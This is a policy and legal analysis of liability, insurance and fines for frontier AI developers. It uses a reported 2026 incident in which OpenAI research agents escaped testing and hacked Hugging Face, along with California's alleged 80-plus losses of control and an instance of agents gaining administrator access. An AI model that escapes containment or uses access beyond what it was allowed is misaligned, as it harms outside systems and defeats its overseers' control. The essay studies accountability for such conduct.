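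A person who suffers harm still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. The directive makes the proof easier in two ways. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. In technically complex cases, a court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but would find excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. These rules could decide the case for a patient who was injured by an AI system's advice and cannot inspect the model.

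The directive would have done little for Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it, not companies. Compensation covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that an internal research model drove most of the attack. A model that has never left the laboratory may not have been placed on the market. The new rules therefore protect consumers who use AI products much better than they protect strangers from pre-release tests.

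The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims over AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's or user's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by an escaped AI agent will have to rely on its own country's negligence law, which may not include such a presumption.

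### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the main lawsuit over the attack on 16 November 2026, suing OpenAI on behalf of the state's people rather than over Hugging Face's own losses. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public these experiments were strictly controlled, while ignoring or missing signs over several weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later.

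The state also alleges that the problem is recurring. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Other incidents Bonta cites include attacks on code repositories and foreign government databases, and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with redacted documents and material that was already public. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

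California rests its case on two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety precautions and let agents into other people's systems without permission. In its nuisance claim, the state asks the court to find that unsafe testing endangers the public. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that such testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society.

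The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, and Bonta does not invoke SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, in his introduction. SB 53 could still play a part, since a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The older laws have an advantage because a public nuisance can exist before anybody gets hurt, whereas under SB 53 a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

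That breadth also makes the nuisance claim uncertain. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The decision helps explain why Bonta repeatedly accuses OpenAI of knowing how dangerous its models were. Other courts have resisted using nuisance law this way. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that public nuisance should not extend to making and selling lawful products. OpenAI can cite that reasoning, although a court may distinguish selling a lawful product from letting an experiment escape.

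### What the state wants, and how OpenAI has answered

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. The state also wants the company to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the misconduct and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. These remedies are not damages in the usual sense, and they would not directly compensate Hugging Face for its clean-up costs. Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover those.

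The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. If OpenAI had misled a million users and the court counted one violation per user by each defendant, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications.

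OpenAI first replied, through spokesperson Drew Pusateri, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He also told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had paused some of its training after the incident.

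The point about other labs is only a partial legal defence. If nobody yet knows how to contain such agents, OpenAI can say that it met the standard of a reasonable developer. But the state can respond that a reasonable developer would not run the test until it knew how, and the *T.J. Hooper* decision shows that a whole industry can fall short of that standard. OpenAI's own statements may also hurt it. The company called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and promised more isolated testing environments. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, but an attack that the company itself treated as a warning makes the next incident much easier to foresee.

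The case has moved little since it began. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a newsletter Bonta sent at the end of the same week and mentions no ruling or further filing.

Private groups have sued on the same legal grounds. Four days before Bonta sued, a coalition of non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, Hindustan Times reported in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Private groups have a harder task than the state because a private claimant must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and must have suffered a special injury that differs from the public's to sue for public nuisance.

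### Two proposals in Congress

Two proposals in Congress would give victims and officials a more direct claim over hacking by AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which was written for human hackers and usually requires proof of what the defendant knew or intended. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main terms:

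- an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking;
- a developer would be liable, under both criminal and civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place;
- the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

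OpenAI would have been both operator and developer in July. It could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was testing that ability and had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. The dispute would therefore be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is also the central question in negligence. The bill would mainly change the law by settling that a developer owes strangers a duty to have reasonable safeguards, and by adding the threat of prison.

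Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a draft released the same day, apparently the same one, would help victims sue for damages. The bill would therefore be more useful to a victim seeking money, while Hawley and Murphy focus more on punishment and on orders that officials can obtain.

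Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in the subject but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

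### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

Hawley said that such a law would give AI companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". That is plausible for an incident like the one in July, whose costs a large developer can easily pay, but wrong for harms so large that the developer could not pay the full damages, a problem Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

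Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, it saves society $10 billion (1 percent of $1 trillion), twice its cost. But a developer with $200 billion in assets can lose only $200 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of only $2 billion. A developer that cares only about money would therefore be $3 billion better off, on average, without the precaution.

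Shavell also found that the shortfall depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the developer still pays for a catastrophe that happens despite the precaution, so the precaution only lowers the probability of losing its assets. Under negligence, if the court regards the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing and so avoids the entire 2 percent chance of losing all its assets.

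| Developer's assets | Saving from the precaution under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does a $5 billion precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | Under neither rule |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion | Under negligence only |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | Under negligence; it breaks even under strict liability |

This is a problem for proponents of strict liability for catastrophic AI harm. Strict liability relieves victims of a difficult burden of proof, but in the middle row it gives the developer a weaker reason to take the precaution than negligence does. Negligence has this advantage, however, only if a court can work out what the right precaution was and whether the developer took it. Even the makers of AI understand it poorly, so a court could easily get this wrong, and a developer that expects it to may skip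 the precaution in the hope of escaping liability.

Even the leading developers might be unable to pay for a very large harm. Investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a market value is mostly an estimate of future profits. A developer whose model had just done $1 trillion of damage would probably lose most of its customers, and perhaps its permission to operate, before victims could collect. Cash is a better guide to what victims would receive, and developers have far less of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, relaying a Financial Times report from October 2025, put OpenAI's investor funds at roughly $60 billion.

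A better reply is that companies care about more than expected losses. Executives may fear ruin more than an expected-loss calculation implies, and they and their families would suffer in the catastrophe too. Some developers would take the precaution for these reasons alone. But these motives exist without a liability rule, and a larger damages award doesn't strengthen them once the company has no more to lose.

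Contracts can make matters worse. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term doesn't bind outsiders, so a company attacked by an agent could still sue the provider. But between the provider and its customer, the term shifts the cost to the customer, which usually has fewer assets and knows less about the model.

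### Raising damages for harms that go undetected

A developer may also escape liability because nobody traces the harm to it. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell propose that damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that a court holds the injurer liable. Under this rule, a developer that causes $100 million of harm and faces a one-in-four chance of liability should pay $400 million when a claim succeeds. The first $100 million compensates the victim, and the $300 million beyond the victim's loss is punitive. On average, the developer then pays exactly for the harm it causes.

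The formula gives little reason to increase damages for the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI publicly accepted that its agents were responsible, so q was high. The formula would matter more for the other losses of control that California alleges, if some of the victims never learned whose agents had been in their systems. A court would have to estimate q, but usually only the developer knows how many incidents went unnoticed.

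The multiplier can't solve the judgment-proof problem. If a $1 trillion harm has an even chance of leading to liability, the formula sets damages at $2 trillion, but a developer with $200 billion still pays only $200 billion. The multiplier also means a smaller harm can use up all of a developer's money, because it increases the damages for every harm.

### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil tries to get around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil argues that because courts can't make a developer pay damages after the worst catastrophes, they should make it pay for the risk earlier, in cases about smaller, related incidents. The developer would pay compensation for the small harm and punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable harm it risked. Weil would reserve the largest awards for cases in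 which the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

In the earlier example, the developer can pay $200 billion of the $1 trillion harm, which leaves $800 billion that no court could collect. If near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes and the $5 billion precaution halves the chance of both, it reduces the chance of a near miss from 20 percent to 10 percent. If a court awards a tenth of the uncollectable $800 billion, or $80 billion, after a near miss, the precaution saves the developer $8 billion in expected punitive damages. With the $2 billion it already saved, the total is $10 billion, the same as the saving to society. This is more than the precaution costs, so the developer now takes it, and it can pay the $80 billion award if a near miss still happens.

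Existing law would not permit such an award. California allows punitive damages only if the claimant shows malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, so a merely careless developer would not owe any. The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few awards above nine times the compensation will be lawful. If a near miss cost its victim $20 million, an award of $80 billion would be 4,000 times as large.

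Weil's supporters could answer that the Supreme Court has sometimes considered potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But that harm would have fallen on the person suing. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by replacing the award with a charge payable to the state, though constitutional limits on excessive fines would still apply.

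The practical objections are at least as serious. A court would need to know how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, which nobody knows because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. If the true number were 100 instead of ten, the right award would be $8 billion. Two honest experts could differ by more than that, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

Heavy damages for near misses, such as an $80 billion award, would also give developers a strong reason to hide incidents as well as prevent them. The state frontier laws don't require reports of most near misses, so concealment would often be legal. Weil's scheme would work best for incidents that victims discover themselves, as Hugging Face did, and poorly for those that only the developer can see. The scheme would therefore need a reporting duty with its own penalties.

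Despite these objections, the proposal addresses a gap that the usual remedies leave open. An award far below the ideal figure would still give the developer more reason to take the precaution than it has now. In the example, an award of $30 billion after each near miss would be enough, because it would add $3 billion to the $2 billion that the precaution already saves the developer, and the total would cover the precaution's cost.

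### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Insurance increases the money victims can collect, but it helps prevent accidents only if the insurer charges careless developers more. Shavell's 1986 paper explains why developers won't buy enough voluntarily. A company that can lose only $200 billion has little reason to pay for protection against the other $800 billion.

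With compulsory insurance, the developer in the example would pay for more of the expected harm through its premiums. If it had to buy $300 billion of cover beyond its own $200 billion, a fair premium would be $6 billion without the precaution and $3 billion with it. The $3 billion saved on premiums and the $2 billion saved on its own assets would together equal the cost of the precaution, so with any more cover, the precaution would save the developer more than it cost. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, it charges everyone the same premium, and a developer with full cover may take even less care than before. Mandatory audits could make compulsory insurance more effective by giving insurers information on which to base their premiums.

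Insurers willing to sell the cover are hard to find. The insurance broker Aon estimated the global reinsurance industry's capital at around $700 billion in 2024, which also has to pay for hurricanes and earthquakes. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. The Decoder put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at only about $300 million in 2025, when the company was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself. Self-insurance doesn't address the judgment-proof problem, because the money already belongs to the developer.

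Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an absolute exclusion for several kinds of professional and directors' cover. National Law Review compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers excluded the risk from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it. Some insurers already sell policies specifically for AI. If the comparison holds, the exclusions may be a step towards a market for AI cover. For now they leave gaps, and a legislature that immediately required high cover could stop even careful developers, because nobody would sell them the policy.

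Weil's punitive damages would also be hard to insure. California's Supreme Court held in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999) that public policy forbids insurers to pay a policyholder's punitive damages, because the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. A developer in California would have to pay an award for a near miss from its own assets unless the legislature changed that rule.

Keith reports a proposal from the panel to copy the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Each operator of a large American reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would raise more money than any single insurer offers, and it would give developers a financial reason to care about one another's safety. But there are more than 90 reactors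 and only a handful of frontier developers, so each developer would have to contribute much more. Price-Anderson also caps what the operators owe and leaves Congress to decide compensation above the cap. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, a pool of $16 billion would cover 1.6 percent of the harm.

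## How large the fines are beside a leading developer's revenue

Any large frontier developer can afford the fines in the three state laws, but not necessarily the damages for a catastrophe. A developer may earn so much that a fine gives it no reason to change.

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual test in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. For a company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, a fine deters a violation when

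p × F > G

Here G is what the developer gains from the violation, such as the money saved by skipping a test or the profit from an earlier release. F is the fine and p is the probability that the state imposes and collects it, so the left-hand side is the expected penalty. If p is 25 percent, a $1 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $250,000. That is enough to stop a developer from skipping a test that costs $100,000, but not from skipping one that would delay a release and cost it $10 million in profit.

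Becker's analysis implies that a state can make up for weak detection with larger fines, which is often cheaper than hiring more inspectors. A statutory maximum limits how far it can do this. If the fine cannot exceed $1 million, even perfect detection will not deter a violation worth $2 million to the developer.

### The maximum fines in law and in proposed bills

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
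|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law, in force | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, in force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Law, in force | 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
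| New York, RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposal | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones |
| US Senate, Schatz-Warner bill | Proposal | $250,000 per violation per day |
| US House, AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations involving an emergency order |

The state amounts come from the penalty clauses in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act. Because the amount depends on severity, a typical fine should be below the maximum. The European figures come from the European Commission's *Article 101*, which covers providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently break the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has had the power to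 impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

The daily fines given for the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) come from the text of the bill. That bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The amounts for the other two proposals come from press reports. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, gives the amounts for RAISE Act 2.0, and Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives the amount for the Schatz-Warner bill.

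Legislators in California and New York considered maximum fines ten times as large as the present ones. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Legislature's analysis. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's governor had pressed for lower penalties, and a commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest".

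Other lawyers disagree. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) described California's $1 million penalty as a "high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance and careful documentation. Under Becker's test, both views can be right, depending on the violation. Publishing a framework on time or filing an incident report costs a developer little, so even a modest expected penalty may exceed the savings from skipping them. But if complying means holding back a finished model for a month, it can cost far more than $1 million.

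### The fines in minutes and hours of revenue

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its annual revenue run rate had passed $47 billion. That is about $129 million a day, or $89,000 a minute. The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer has revenue of just over $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day.

| Fine | Time Anthropic needed to take in that sum, at its May 2026 run rate | Time for a developer with $500 million a year |
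|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in any of the three states) | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| $3 million (later violation in New York or Illinois) | 34 minutes | 2 days |
| $20 million (one day of defying an emergency order under the House bill) | 4 hours | 15 days |
| $90 million (30 days of a repeat violation under RAISE Act 2.0) | 17 hours | 66 days |

The figure for Anthropic is probably too low for December, because the company's run rate rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. At $70 billion a year, Anthropic would earn enough to cover a $3 million fine in 23 minutes and a $90 million fine in 11 hours. At $100 billion, the times would be 16 minutes and 8 hours.

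A fixed dollar maximum is 94 times as large a share of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue as for one with $47 billion. It therefore has the least effect on the companies likely to have the most capable models. Restoring the higher maximums that New York dropped would make little difference, since Anthropic would earn $30 million in less than six hours.

Once all three acts apply in full, a developer that breaks its framework could owe California, New York and Illinois $1 million each for the same conduct if it is a first violation, and $7 million in total for a later one. At the May run rate, $7 million is 78 minutes of revenue.

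These comparisons show how easily a company could pay a fine, but not whether the fine would deter it. Revenue overstates what a frontier developer keeps, because much of it goes to computing. More importantly, Becker's test compares the fine with the gain from the violation. A company with $47 billion in revenue still has no financial reason to risk a $1 million fine to save $10,000. Revenue matters when a violation lets the developer sell a model sooner, because the gain then grows with the size of its business. If an early release raised Anthropic's revenue by 1 percent, the company would take in about $1.3 million more a day at the May rate. If half of that were profit, it would earn enough to cover a $3 million fine within five days. Being first may be worth much more than the extra sales.

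### Why a percentage of turnover lags behind growth

The EU's maximum fine rises with the size of the company. For a developer with steady revenue, 3 percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue, far more than any American state can now fine a developer for a single violation. But the percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, when a fast-growing company may have earned much less.

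Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion. Three percent of that is $270 million, roughly two days of revenue at the May 2026 pace. The actual maximum fine would be lower, because turnover is the revenue booked over the whole year, which for a growing company is less than December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Suppose a company's run rate rises in a straight line from $1 billion in January to $9 billion in December. It books about $5 billion for the year, so the maximum fine is $150 million. If its run rate then reaches $47 billion, it earns that amount in 28 hours.

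More generally, a maximum of 3 percent of the preceding year's turnover equals about 11 days of current revenue divided by the multiple by which revenue has grown since then. The maximum is five or six days of revenue for a company that has doubled in size, and about one day for a company that has grown tenfold. The alternative maximum of €15 million is the higher of the two only when the preceding year's turnover was below €500 million. A developer with no sales last year and billions of euros in sales this year could therefore be fined no more than €15 million.

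A slow investigation would partly correct the lag if the courts read Article 101 of the AI Act as they read EU competition law. Competition law also bases its maximum fines on the preceding business year, which the courts normally take to mean the last full year before the Commission's decision. On that reading, a 2028 decision about a 2026 violation would base the maximum on 2027 turnover, so it would have grown with the company. The developer would still have had two years to profit from the violation.

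A legislature could avoid the lag by tying the fine to something more recent. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximums as 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those fines could have reached $100 million and $300 million. The larger fine is slightly above 3 percent of Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025, and it does not depend on the company's sales the year before. However, training cost is a poor measure of how much a developer earns from a model, and a company that learned to train more cheaply would also face smaller fines.

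### What counts as one violation

The state maximums apply to each violation, so the total fine depends on how a court counts violations. The three penalty clauses list the failures a state can punish, but they do not define when one failure ends and another begins.

Suppose a developer promises to run a certain test before every release, skips it for four models, and keeps each model on sale for 90 days before the state finds out.

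| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each model on each day | 360 | $360 million | $1.08 billion |

The last column assumes that every violation after the first counts as a later one, even within the same lawsuit. A court might instead reserve the $3 million maximum for a developer that has already lost a case. Fines for four violations would then total at most $4 million in New York also.

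Counting violations by model seems the most natural reading when a developer skips a promised test or transparency report for each release. Counting by day seems less likely, because legislators specify daily counting when they want it. *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103*, a New York statute on social media companies' terms of service, sets a maximum of $15,000 "per violation per day" and treats each day of certain failures as a violation. The frontier laws in New York and Illinois set a daily penalty of $1,000 for registration failures, but no daily penalty for more serious ones. At its May run rate, Anthropic took in $1,000 in less than a second. A developer's lawyers would argue that the legislature deliberately omitted daily counting from the main penalties, and the proposal to add it through RAISE Act 2.0 supports that argument.

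False statements are harder to count. If a developer made the same misleading claim about its safeguards in a blog post, a press interview and a legislative hearing, a court could count one violation or three. The number of violations can matter more than the maximum fine for each. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, each violation carries at most $2,500, but a court could find a very large number of them. The constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the total. California courts consider the defendant's ability to pay when they apply the ban, but that would not help a company of Anthropic's size much.

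Daily fines also give a developer more reason to stop a violation. Suppose a violation earns $500,000 a day and the chance of being fined, p, is 25 percent. A single $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000, which the developer earns back in half a day, and everything it earns after that is profit. A fine of $1 million a day has an expected cost of $250,000 a day, which still leaves the developer an expected profit of $250,000 a day. At $3 million a day, the expected cost is $750,000 a day, more than the violation earns, so the developer does better to stop.

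Several bills in Congress would fine developers for each day a violation continues. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report certain incidents and fine them up to $2 million per violation, with each further day treated as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. A developer that concealed an incident for 100 days beyond the deadline could owe about $200 million instead of $2 million. The penalty clause of S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, sets a minimum of $1 million a day and no maximum, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Unlike the maximums in the table, a minimum prevents a court that thinks the violation trivial from imposing a very small fine.

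The House bill does not count a minor violation or technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it means the daily fine may never begin for small failures. Paying the fine, at most $20 million a day, could also cost a developer less than obeying. If the government ordered a developer to shut down a model that brought in $60 million a day, the developer could leave it running, pay the maximum fine, and keep $40 million a day before running costs, unless a court stepped in.

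### Settlements, appeals and delay

A company rarely pays the maximum. Most American civil cases end in a settlement, which saves both sides the cost of a trial. If the state could ask for $10 million and had an even chance of winning it, the two sides would have reason to settle for about $5 million, or less if the attorney general wanted a quick result.

Low maximum penalties can also make a lawsuit less likely. Suing a frontier developer requires technical experts and may take years, so a state could easily spend more than $1 million to win a $1 million penalty. An attorney general may still sue to establish a principle or obtain a court order, and Illinois pays its penalties into a fund connected with the attorney general's office. But an office with limited staff will tend to prioritize cases worth more money. A larger fine would then increase the expected penalty both directly, through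 F, and indirectly, by raising p.

The European Commission can fine a developer without suing first, whereas a state attorney general must sue. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. It must also consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The developer can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The possibility of an increase makes an appeal slightly riskier, but a developer that expects the court to uphold the fine loses little by appealing.

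Delay reduces the cost of a fine even when the amount stays the same. If a developer can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $4 million fine due in three years costs it about $3 million today. A growing company can also pay the fine more easily later. If its revenue triples during the case, a fine equal to 34 minutes of revenue at the time of the violation equals 11 minutes of revenue when the company pays.

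### Whether a small fine can still matter

The formula so far counts only the fine. If R is the value of the customers, investors and goodwill a company also loses when a violation becomes public, the test becomes p × (F + R) > G. For a leading developer, R could easily be larger than F. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that a company that breaks SB 53 could lose goodwill among people who use AI. This is a lawyer's prediction, but the sums involved make it plausible. Losing one customer that spends $10 million a year would reduce a developer's annual revenue by more than the total of three $3 million fines.

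Investors' reactions could matter even more. If the stock market values a developer at $1 trillion, a 0.1% fall in its share price erases $1 billion, more than 300 times the largest state fine for one violation. Executives and employees who own shares would lose money too. Whether the price falls depends on what investors learn. A finding that a company hid serious accidents may make them doubt its other statements, while a finding that it published a document late probably won't. Some investors might even be reassured that the law limits the penalty for a violation to $1 million.

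Customers also have more reason to punish a developer for some violations than for others. A bank that buys an AI system cares whether the system leaks its data, but it has much less direct interest in whether the developer skipped a test for biological weapons, because that danger falls mostly on people outside the contract. R may therefore be smallest for the catastrophic risks that the state laws target.

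Most of the reputational damage comes from publicity about the violation rather than the size of the fine. A court judgment with a $1 penalty could hurt a developer's reputation as much as one with a $1 million penalty, and a settlement in which the company admits nothing could hurt it less than either. If reputational damage is what deters developers, the state gains more from detecting violations and publishing clear findings than from moderately raising the maximum fine.

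A first violation also raises the maximum fine for later ones by $2 million in New York and Illinois. At a 25 percent probability, this adds $500,000 to the expected cost of each later violation, a small sum for a leading developer. A record of violations may matter more in other ways, since a judge is less likely to believe that a second violation was an accident, and the House bill would require officials to consider previous violations when they set a fine.

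Under RAISE Act 2.0, PYMNTS reports, a senior officer would have to certify the developer's filings. An executive who signs a false one may worry about their career and legal position even if the company can easily pay the fine. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, so a well-funded start-up could no longer avoid these duties by having little revenue. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would require state-licensed auditors and could restrict a developer's computing power, a restriction the company could not simply pay to avoid.

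## What enforcement against AI developers has done so far

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine against a developer under California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The main duties under New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. Authorities and private claimants have demanded large sums from AI companies under older data protection and copyright laws but have collected only part of the money.

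### Two complaints under California's SB 53

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. In its safety framework, the company had promised safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

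OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

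The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that the developer wrote itself. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state here, but they also tend to interpret penalty laws narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. The state would also have to prove the violation, which would be hard if nobody can measure autonomy well.

In September, the Midas Project made a complaint that outsiders can check more easily. OpenAI had published a new framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to meet its legal duties. It has risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three for every danger.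 OpenAI's safety reports for the next three releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) contain no tiers.

OpenAI used its older Preparedness Framework instead. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, rates three models as high risk for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

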